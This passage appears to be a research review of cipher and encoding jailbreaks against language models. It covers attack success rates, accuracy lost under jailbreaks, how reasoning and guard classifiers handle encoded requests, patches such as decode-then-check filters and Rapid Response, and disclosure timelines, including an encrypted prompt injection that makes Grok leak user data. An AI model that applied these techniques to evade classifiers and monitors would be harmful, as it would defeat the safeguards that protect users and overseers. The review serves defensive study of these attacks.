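*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao et al., 2025) also found that its attack failed for different reasons on different models. The attack encodes only the harmful words and tries another cipher after each failure. Within ten tries, it succeeded on 88% of JailbreakBench requests with Falcon3-10B (a small open-weight model), 68% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failures on the two commercial models were mostly refusals, while those on Falcon3 had more varied causes, including the model misreading the request and answering too vaguely.

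Some of these successes depended on harmless decoy questions that Chen and colleagues had used along with the ciphers. Without the decoys, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% to 13%, although the rate on Claude rose slightly. When Chen and colleagues tried Handa and colleagues' ciphers on the same models, the ciphers succeeded on 42% of the requests to Falcon3, 22% to Claude and 3% to Gemini.

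### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals and still make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers, so refusals don't count as mistakes. The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in accuracy, so if a model normally gets 90% of its answers right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is one third.

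Measuring how much a jailbreak reduces accuracy requires questions with known answers, which most harmful requests lack. Nikolić and colleagues used questions such as school maths problems, and made models refuse them through a system prompt or further training. They also rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused without extra training. When a system prompt caused the refusals, adding an instruction to answer restored normal accuracy, so the losses under other jailbreaks must have come from the jailbreaks themselves.

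Those losses varied widely, often even between attacks with similar success rates. An attack that shows the model many examples of compliant answers barely reduced accuracy, while PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, reduced it by up to 92% on school maths. Translating hard competition problems into another language reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 40%.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, did not generally have a lower jailbreak tax. But none of their eight attacks was a cipher, so we can learn little from their results about whether better decoding improves the answer.

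### What stronger models lose

Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang, Bao and Wei, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards, so they were more elaborate than most published ones.

The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and the other four cover biological knowledge, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. For each jailbreak, and for the plain questions, they tried ten ways of asking, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best score.

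The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks. The last column averages the relative losses on the five benchmarks. The figures for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking are published, and the others are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | DNA cloning | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
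| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

The average loss falls with each increase in capability. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better under a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Most of its remaining loss came from the cloning questions, where thinking greatly improved its score without a jailbreak but helped less with one. On the other four benchmarks, its loss averaged about 3.5%.

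Better decoding explains much of the trend. In transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, the researchers found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku could not. Base64, Morse code and number-for-letter spellings barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy, while a few elaborate codes still reduced every model's accuracy substantially.

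Jailbreaks that added more tokens to a request caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, while the statistical improbability of the encoded text had no significant relationship with the loss. This supports the suspicion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on Bacon's cipher partly because the cipher makes text so much longer.

Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the average relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biological knowledge questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak leaves a model less capacity for answering the question, but they did not test this. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark, as one would expect if it often failed to decode the question and so never got to reason about it.

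The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues about model size may come from the choice of attacks. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a better decoder can recover it. An attack such as PAIR can alter or bury the question, and a stronger model can't restore information the rewrite removed. The measures also differ. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy over all questions, so if Haiku refused some because they looked suspicious, those refusals would appear as lost ability.

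Their results may not transfer to real misuse, since they tested harmless questions on models from one company. Longer tasks may also be harder to complete in code. In a preliminary test, they gave 30 biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals, working as an agent that could search the web and delegate work. By default, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain English, which a monitor could read. When the researchers pushed it to stay in code, its score fell by only 1.7% with ROT13 but by 60.7% with Morse code. The average loss across nine jailbreaks, some of them not ciphers, was 40%. Even when pushed, the agent lapsed into plain text in a quarter to three quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher.

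### Ciphers against a deployed classifier

A model's ability to decode a cipher doesn't help an attacker if a classifier blocks the exchange. Zhu and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests against the classifier that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The classifier blocked most ciphers almost every time, including many that severely reduced the model's accuracy. A few complex ones evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's capability by roughly a third.

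Even these figures may overstate the danger from ciphers, because an attempt counts as evasion whenever the classifier doesn't block the exchange. If the model misread the request and replied with nonsense, the classifier would have little to block, and the attempt would still count. The capability figures come from separate, harmless questions, so they don't measure how many of the 25 requests received a useful answer.

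Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe, partly because an attack optimised against the classifier evaded it at least 92% of the time and reduced capability by less than 5%. That attack required an automated search, so it was not a low-effort transformation. The advice also makes sense for ciphers, because a cipher that lowers today's model's accuracy by a third may lower its successor's by much less.

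### Whether reasoning protects or exposes a model

Reasoning can protect a model by turning an encoded request into plain text, which the model's safety training covers. This happened in OpenAI's ROT13 example. Rivasseau switched reasoning off because models that were allowed to reason decoded his requests into English first, which defeated the attack on the model. He believes a separate classifier would still have missed the coded exchange.

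Chen and colleagues tested 12 models, including four reasoning models. All the reasoning models except DeepSeek-R1 resisted single ciphers much better than the other models did. For every model without reasoning, at least one of 21 ciphers worked on more than 93% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model. The models also differed in their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

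*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) offers a closer comparison because it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. It stacked one to six ciphers on each request. Reasoning seemed to help the model resist a single cipher, but with two or more, the attack succeeded more often when reasoning was on. With reasoning on, the success rate also peaked higher, at over 65%, and at a larger number of ciphers.

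These results are consistent with each other if reasoning acts like an increase in model strength. If a model can already decode a cipher without reasoning, writing out the plain request mainly makes it more likely to recognise the harm. If it can't, reasoning turns a confused reply into either a harmful answer or a refusal, so the attack's success rate can only stay the same or rise.

Whether the model answers or refuses depends on its safety training. DeepSeek-R1 could reason but remained vulnerable, and o1 often answered past-tense requests even after noting in its reasoning that they might be harmful. Those requests were already in plain English, so the model did not need reasoning to decode them.

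More thinking does not necessarily make a model's judgement more careful either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models. A model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning predicted fairly accurately whether it would refuse, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth more likely to refuse both.

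Ri and colleagues' findings suggest that any protection against ciphers comes from decoding the request early rather than from long deliberation afterwards. However, they did not focus on encoded requests, whose harm the model may not be able to judge until it has decoded them.

Switching reasoning off also makes the jailbroken model less accurate. Under the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 averaged 70.9% on GPQA Diamond without extended thinking and 87.3% with it. It scored 92.4% on the plain questions with maximum thinking. An attacker who had to disable thinking to avoid a refusal would therefore lose about 23% of the model's best accuracy on these questions, compared with 5.5% if the jailbreak worked with thinking on.

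## Fixes aimed at a single transformation

A patch is any change to a model, classifier or product that stops a known transformation from working. The four main kinds of patch differ in how much the developer has to know about the attack and how much the patch inconveniences ordinary users.

| Patch | What the developer needs to know | What shipping it takes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More refusal examples in training | Enough about the rule to transform many requests | Retraining and retesting the main model | Over-refusal, sometimes weaker answers |
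| Rewriting or decoding the input | Nothing for a paraphrase, the exact encoding for a decoder | A new step before the check | Delay, changed wording |
| A classifier trained on the attack | A few examples | Retraining a small separate model | Blocked harmless requests |
| A product rule | Which feature the attack depends on | Often only a change of settings | Slower replies or a lost feature |

### More refusal examples

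To cover a new transformation, a developer can train the model further on transformed requests paired with refusals, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did for the past tense. This is probably the slowest patch, because further training can damage unrelated abilities and the developer has to retest the whole model. It is also the only one of the four that still protects an open-weight model when someone runs it on their own computer, although people who have the old version can keep using it.

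Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, left the main model unchanged and trained a copy of it on refusals of just 36 harmful requests. The two models then jointly determine the first few tokens of each reply. If the original model gives a token probability p and the copy gives it p′, the combined value before rescaling is

p + α(p′ − p)

where α sets the copy's influence. Suppose the original would begin with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the copy has these the other way round. With α = 0.8, the values become 24% for "Sure" and 66% for "Sorry". On a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so little changes. The method can stop a cipher only if the copy refuses requests in that cipher. Xu and colleagues trained the copy on plain requests, and none of the six jailbreaks in their main tests was an encoding.

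### Paraphrase and back-translation

A model that paraphrases each request before the main model sees it would turn "HoW do i bKae BrAed?" into "How do I bake bread?" Ordinary refusal training would then apply to a harmful request cleaned up this way. But a faithful paraphrase of "How did people bake bread?" is still about the past, so the past-tense attack would still work. A paraphraser that can't decode "Ipx ep J cblf csfbe?" may copy it unchanged, which lets the attack through, or produce nonsense, which also spoils harmless requests in the same code.

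Back-translation starts from the answer instead, so the defender doesn't need to know which transformation the user applied. Suppose a user sends the bread question encoded with a letter shift, and the model replies in English with a recipe. A second model reads only the recipe and guesses the request, "How do I bake bread?" The main model then receives that guess as a new request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original recipe.

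Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this on older models in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. Against persuasive rewordings, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 8% of attacks without a defence, 38% with paraphrasing and 70% with back-translation. Back-translation was weaker when PAIR could keep rewriting its requests against the defended system. On Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, it then stopped 56% of attacks, while paraphrasing stopped 4%. In most of the tests, including those with PAIR, an attack counted as stopped unless GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm, so some stopped attacks may have produced partly harmful answers.

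The extra steps raised the average time for a harmless request on Vicuna from 42 seconds to 87. Stopping the second reply after 20 tokens, by which point a refusal has usually begun, reduced the average to 50 seconds. Answer quality fell from 6.80 to 6.34 on a ten-point scale.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guessing model may not be able to handle ciphers. The problem arises when the answer itself is encoded, and it is probably made worse by a precaution against over-refusal, which discards any guess that fits the answer poorly and releases the answer. If the guessing model can't read an encoded answer, its guess will probably fit poorly, and the user will receive the answer unchecked. Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of guessing model made little difference, so a small one may be enough, but only for answers it can read.

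### Decoding before checking

A decode-then-check defence turns a known encoding back into plain text and passes that text to a classifier. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for customer-service chatbots, based on the classifier Llama Guard. The system first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. If the text isn't Zulu, the system tries every letter shift and keeps the result that looks most like English. For example, "Ipx ep J cblf csfbe?" would reach the classifier as "How do I bake bread?"

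| Transformation | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Part of the improvement came from training Llama Guard on examples of all ten attacks in the test, which Yang and colleagues did in 58 minutes on two graphics cards. The decoder was built to undo only three of the ten: Base64, Caesar and Zulu. Across all ten, the block rate was 57.7% for plain Llama Guard, 76.2% with decoding alone, 92.3% with training alone and 94.1% with both. Even if training alone stopped all of the other seven attacks, it must have blocked about 74% of the Base64, Caesar and Zulu requests on average to reach 92.3% overall.

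A guard that blocks so many encoded requests without a decoder may simply have learned to treat encoded text as dangerous. Its extra training contained only harmful prompts, so it had no examples of harmless encoded text to correct this. In tests on harmless requests, all in plain English, DecipherGuard wrongly blocked only 1.1%. Yang and colleagues did not test it on harmless encoded text or on an attack missing from its training data.

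Encodings are also hard to recognise reliably. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), another system that decodes Base64 before classifying, looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 set. The word "cake" passes that test, so a system needs another way to tell whether decoding has produced real text. *Broken-Token* (2025) counts characters per token instead of decoding. Ordinary words often fit into one or two tokens, while encoded text breaks into many small ones. This method can flag a cipher that the defender has never seen, but it can't tell a harmful message from a harmless one. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes harmless examples that would expose a system that treats any use of encoding as harmful, such as a request to decode a Base64 greeting or a question about why web addresses write a space as "%20".

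Many decoders work from a fixed list of formats. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) normalizes Unicode, decodes seven formats and then checks four versions of the input against 93 text patterns. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that a guard that decoded outgoing data to look for a leaked secret failed every time against ROT13, which was not on its list.

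A filter can miss stacked encodings even when every layer is on its list, because decoding the outer layer may reveal another. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it at every level. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) recommends a similar method for AI agents.

### When the guard reads less than the model

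Small guard models are bad at decoding text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) tested two open-weight classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 formats. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 requests in any of 12 ciphers and standard encodings, including Base64 and Morse code. When the requests were written with look-alike letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 and WildGuard blocked 75. The general-purpose model underlying Llama Guard 3 could not decode 12 of the 19 formats at all, and the one underlying WildGuard could not decode 14. The guards probably couldn't decode them either, although measurements of their internal activity were inconclusive for the ciphers.

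The right patch depends on why a guard failed. When invisible characters separated the letters of a request, the guards sometimes labelled it safe even though their internal activity indicated harm. This happened with about 8% of requests on Llama Guard 3 and 7% on WildGuard. More training on labelling requests could plausibly fix those cases, but it can't help when a guard never recovers the request's content from the altered text.

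One remedy is to have the main model decode the request, since it can usually decode any request it can answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) on two small models that accept images. The model restates the request in plain language, a guard checks the restatement, and if it passes, the model answers the original request. The attacker had eleven disguises, five in text and six in images, and succeeded if any of them worked.

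Without a guard, the attacker succeeded on 89% of requests to one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That model also refused 26% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. The table shows the effects of two of the five guards.

| What the guard checks | WildGuard: attack success | WildGuard: over-refusal | Llama Guard 3: attack success | Llama Guard 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 77% | 48% | 66% | 29% |
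| Decoded request | 68% | 62% | 78% | 33% |
| Decoded request and the text before decoding | 43% | 83% | 49% | 36% |

Decoding alone made Llama Guard 3 worse, mostly because of one attack that disguises a request as computer code. The guard blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but only 21% after the model had restated them as prose. Restating a request can remove the signs that a guard relies on. Checking both versions helped every guard, but it usually increased over-refusal sharply and took about 1.9 times as long as using a guard alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried a decoder ten times larger on nine of the disguises, and the trade-off remained.

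Weak filters also have theoretical limits. Ball (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proves that some language models can have no efficient prompt filter, because no such filter could distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This doesn't mean that every commercial chatbot is such a model. *Unread or Unenforced?* describes a practical counterpart, in which Fairoze and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that a target model could read but a smaller filter couldn't. The prompts got past four commercial systems and fourteen open-weight guards.

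### Rapid Response

To extend refusal training or build a decoder, a developer has to know how the transformation works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how much a developer could do with only a few examples of a new attack. Their method has three steps:

1. Observe a few successful jailbreaks. They assume that a slower review can identify these after the answers have gone out.
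2. Generate many variants. A language model summarises the strategy behind an example and applies it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Adapt the defence, using the examples, the variants and harmless requests.

The test covered six families of attack. For each, the developer saw examples of one version and then faced new requests in both that version and a different one.

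| Family | Version the developer saw | Different version |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| Crescendo | Gradual steering over several messages | The same, with encoded messages |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by another model | Added translation, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | A request hidden in a table or program | A request hidden in a paragraph |
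| Skeleton Key | Asking for a warning instead of a refusal | Also asking for a compliant opening |
| Many-shot | Many examples of harmful answers | More examples |

The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of adapting the defence:

- fine-tuning the guard
- writing text patterns that match the attack
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
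- showing the guard the five most similar known attacks
- adding a safety reminder to the user's message

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example from each family, it reduced average attack success by 99.6% on the version the developer had seen and by 93.6% on the different version. Text patterns also cut success on the familiar version more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on the different one, as expected, since a pattern matches particular wording that a new version can avoid.

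Fine-tuning also benefited most from the generated variants. Without any, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time on average across both versions. With the full set, that rate fell to about 1.3%, while the rates for text patterns and the simple classifier fell only by about half. Generating more variants helped more than using a stronger model to write them.

The fine-tuned guard hardly increased refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user messages to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues had set its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the guard had not merely become stricter. They note that training the guard on WildChat messages may have made this result look better than it otherwise would.

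The averages are less informative about ciphers, which were only one of the six families. Llama Guard 3, the successor to the guard in these tests, blocked none of the Morse requests in *Unread or Unenforced?*, so a fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 that stopped Morse may well have been reacting to how the text looked. Testing on WildChat would reveal little about how often such a guard blocks harmless Morse messages, since few people write to a chatbot in Morse.

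The model also sometimes made mistakes when generating the variants. In one published example, it wrote a request in ASCII codes that decoded to a muddled question instead of the intended one. A short program would be more reliable for ciphers.

### Keeping a guard up to date

A patch based on observed attacks comes too late for the first victims. Peng and colleagues therefore consider this approach better suited to misuse that needs many exchanges than to cases where one answer could cause great harm. It also depends on somebody finding and reporting the attack. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to take reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws. Anthropic was also working with other companies on a severity score, which could help developers prioritize reports.

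More recent systems repeat the update as new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small guard in production through six updates, each prompted by a confirmed threat. The current guard helps filter the training data for its successor, so the successor could misread the same encodings. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers on a schedule the operator sets, such as weekly or monthly. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard against an attacking program that also keeps changing, and reports that the guard catches 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure how often the guard blocks harmless requests.

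Developers sometimes decide that a single patch isn't enough. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that government testers found in its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic patched one that let attackers get past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. When testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one encoding. It also says its improved detection recognises disguised content whatever the encoding, but gives no figures.

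### Product rules

A provider can also remove a feature the attack depends on. Rivasseau's random ciphers relied on the option to switch off written reasoning, so a provider could make reasoning compulsory, either for everyone or only for inputs that look encoded. The provider wouldn't need to know the cipher or retrain the model, but users would wait longer and pay for more tokens. The rule would do little to protect a model like DeepSeek-R1, which remained vulnerable despite its reasoning, and it could make stacked ciphers more effective.

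CipherChat and Bijection Learning require control of the system prompt, so denying users that control would block both attacks as published. Users of consumer chatbots usually lack it already. Businesses that build their own products on a model need it, so this restriction would hurt them.

The bluntest rule is to block any prompt the classifier can't confidently label. SecurityBrief UK reports that Claude Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers may block a harmless prompt when they can't clearly establish that it is safe. Applied to encoded text, this rule needs no decoder, but it would also block a programmer who pastes in a harmless file containing Base64.

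## How quickly transformations were closed

Developers can patch a known attack quickly, since retraining a guard on a single example can stop most attacks of the same kind. It is much harder to find out how quickly they have done so. For most published transformations, the evidence is one study in which the attack worked and a later one in which it worked less well, usually on a different model.

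### Why patch dates are hard to establish

Software companies usually announce security fixes, and serious flaws get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks don't get CVE entries, and developers often say nothing about them in public, as Rivasseau points out in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026).

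A provider can retrain a classifier, edit the system prompt or switch users to a new version of the model without changing the chatbot's name, and an outsider sees only that the attack has stopped working. Some changes apply only to certain accounts. During the *h4rm3l* experiments, Anthropic added safety filters to the researchers' account. A team re-testing an attack from an account like that could mistake a restriction on that account for a general fix.

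Providers also withdraw old models, which can make an exact re-test impossible. *AJF* (2025), a study of an attack that adapts to how well the target understands its input, took most of its older comparison figures from the CodeChameleon study. The version of GPT-4 used for those figures was no longer available, so the new tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

In late 2023, Yong and colleagues found that Base64 worked far less often on GPT-4 than Wei and colleagues had reported earlier that year. OpenAI may have added protection in between, but the two teams used different requests and different standards for success, so the drop doesn't prove there was a fix.

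### What a sound re-test holds fixed

A sound re-test changes only the version of the model or product. It keeps the same harmful requests, number of tries, judge, system prompt, and settings for randomness and reasoning. To find out whether the model itself has improved, researchers also need to keep the surrounding filters the same or switch them off, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial chatbot.

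Two controls help to explain why a transformation works less often on a new version of a model. Sending the same requests untransformed shows whether the new version refuses more in general. Sending harmless requests in the transformed form shows whether it can still read them, since a model that has become worse at Morse code would also look safer against requests written in it.

Reusing the old prompts tests whether those particular texts still work, while generating new ones tests whether the transformation still works. For a Caesar cipher the two tests are the same, because the cipher always turns a given request into the same text. For past-tense rewrites the results may differ greatly, because a language model can word the same request in several ways, and a developer could have trained on the published examples without covering others.

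### Eleven attacks on twelve models

The JailMeter study comes fairly close to this standard. Besides comparing judges, Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 published jailbreaks on four Llama models and eight GPT models, ordered by release date. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and prepared one attack text per question for each jailbreak. They judged all the answers with a small model trained to imitate JailMeter.

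At least three of the 11 methods are transformations: past-tense rewording, CodeChameleon, and CodeAttack, which turns a request into computer code. A fourth, DRA, disguises the request inside innocuous text and has the model reconstruct it. The others include role-play, PAIR and Crescendo.

Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better safety training. However, some small models resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the more complicated attacks. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. Huang and colleagues found that rewriting a request can change its meaning, so the model may comply without providing what the original request asked for.

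Huang and colleagues' design probably makes some attacks look weaker than they are. They tried only one past-tense text per question, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 rewrites, so the attack's success rate could be well below theirs even if the model hadn't changed. Huang and colleagues also prepared the texts using only Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, whereas an attacker targeting a newer model could tailor the texts to it.

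The study is still better evidence than the usual re-test, in which researchers run old attacks as baselines for a new one. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026), for example, states that model updates can easily neutralise fixed attacks. That may well be true, but researchers introducing a new attack benefit when older ones do badly, and they have little reason to spend time getting them to work.

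### Changes that nobody intended

An attack can also stop working because of chance differences in training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with three models pretrained on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data within each set of three. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

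The researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then compared the models in pairs. The last column below shows what share of the prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time also got past the other at least that often.

| What the two models shared | Correlation between their failures | Reliable prompts that carried over |
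|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as using different data did. Chang and colleagues also ranked 91 jailbreak templates, fixed texts that an attacker wraps around a request. The same template ranked first for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

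A prompt that works on one model may fail on its successor even if the developer did nothing to patch it. A successor often comes from a new pretraining run, and nearly 40% of the reliable prompts stopped being reliable after such a run, even with identical safety training. Some of that is measurement noise, because 25% stopped being reliable even when the pretraining run was the same.

A new training run mostly changes which prompts work, so it can easily explain why one published prompt fails, but not why a whole transformation goes from succeeding often to almost never. On the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model, another model trained separately on the same data failed only about 7% less often. The models had at most a billion parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

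### What is known about each transformation

The table lists the dates for the main transformations. "Unknown" in the third column may mean that researchers never told developers, or that they did but didn't publish the date. The last row is an attack on Grok in which a web page supplies encrypted instructions and the key.

| Transformation | Published | Reported to developers | First evidence of a fix | Latest re-test |
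|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2023 | Unknown | 2023, on GPT-4 | 2026: six fixed methods, including Base64, succeeded in 0.17% of tries on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Caesar, Morse and ASCII codes | 2023 | Unknown | Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, on one benchmark | 2026: 4.7% on GPT-5.5 and 0.8% on Claude Opus 4.8, averaged with Atbash |
| Translation into Bengali | 2023 | Unknown | 2025: 0.8% on GPT-4o, against 13% on GPT-4 | 2025 (the same test) |
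| Translation into Zulu or Scots Gaelic | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026, on small open-weight models, which rarely refused |
| Word-substitution ciphers | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 2025: 22% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| ASCII art | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 2025: 11% to 43% on four small open-weight models |
| Past tense and CodeChameleon | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026, in the JailMeter study |
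| Look-alike characters | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026: two small open-weight models refused over 90% |
| Best-of-N | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026: 62% to 92% within 100 tries on three small open-weight models |
| Random letter codes | 2024 | April and May 2026, for one version | June 2026, on Gemini 3 Flash | June 2026 (the same observation) |
| Verse | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026: 47% on Qwen3-14B |
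| Encrypted instructions | August 20, 2026 | June 3, 2026 | None on Grok | August 19, 2026: still worked on Grok |

Base64 is the only early transformation with evidence of a fix in the same year. For the Caesar cipher and Bengali, the evidence shows only that the attack became weaker at some point between two models, which could be anywhere from a few months to a couple of years. The judges and requests also differ from row to row, so the percentages can't be used to rank the transformations.

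Many of the latest re-tests cover only small open-weight models. These tests are poor evidence about commercial chatbots, which have had several new versions since and often have classifiers in front of them.

Three cases from 2026 have more exact dates because the people who reported the attack or the company that received the report published a timeline.

### The random-cipher reports

Rivasseau reported his attack, which uses random letter codes, to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, but received no meaningful feedback. He then emailed individual researchers at the company, one of whom replied and agreed to circulate a detailed report. OpenAI answered his May 20 report within days and passed it to the teams responsible. Google did not reply to two reports he sent the same day through Gemini's feedback tool.

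The changes Rivasseau noticed came from Google and Anthropic. By June 5, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter answers with less harmful detail. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model to return an error when a developer tries to switch off thinking. His attack depended on switching it off, and he had told Anthropic that compulsory thinking would be the easiest fix. He writes that he would like to believe his report played a role.

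Rivasseau's work may have prompted Anthropic to make thinking compulsory on Fable 5 and Google to update Gemini 3 Flash, but the timing is the only evidence. Anthropic could have had other reasons, and Google may have been updating its model anyway, since it was still a preview version. Rivasseau also reports no new success rate for Gemini and no retests of GPT-5.5 or of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the Claude models on which the attack had worked. Compulsory thinking on Fable 5 doesn't protect those older models. He also warns that coded messages may still get past the classifiers around newer models.

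The patch time in this case also depends heavily on the starting date. Rivasseau held back his paper until September, so both changes came before he published. But random ciphers had been a public jailbreak since 2024, when Huang, Li and Tang described Bijection Learning. Measured from then, the patch time was at least 17 months.

### Encrypted instructions on Grok

The security company Adversa AI found a different attack, described in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), that hides instructions with strong encryption instead of a simple code. A model can undo a letter shift unaided, but it has to run a program to decrypt these instructions. The attack starts when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains the encrypted instructions and the key. Grok decrypts the instructions and follows them, which sends the user's name, approximate location and prompts to the attacker.

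On Grok this is prompt injection, because the user is the victim. Adversa AI also used the method as a jailbreak on Gemini, where the user supplies the encrypted text and gets an answer Gemini would normally refuse to give. Adversa AI has not established how much the strong encryption matters, and says only testing could show whether a weaker encoding would get past the same filters.

Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI, Grok's developer, on June 3, 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on August 4 and August 10 and got no answer. The attack still worked on August 19, eleven weeks after the first report. Adversa AI published its findings the next day but left out the working attack text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica,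 also reported that Grok was still leaking data.

Adversa AI had not told Google about the attack, because of Google's policy on jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate on Gemini still fell sharply between June and August. Adversa AI can't tell whether Google changed its filters, its models or both, and it gives no figures for the drop. It also sells a product that it says blocks the attack, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as serious and current.

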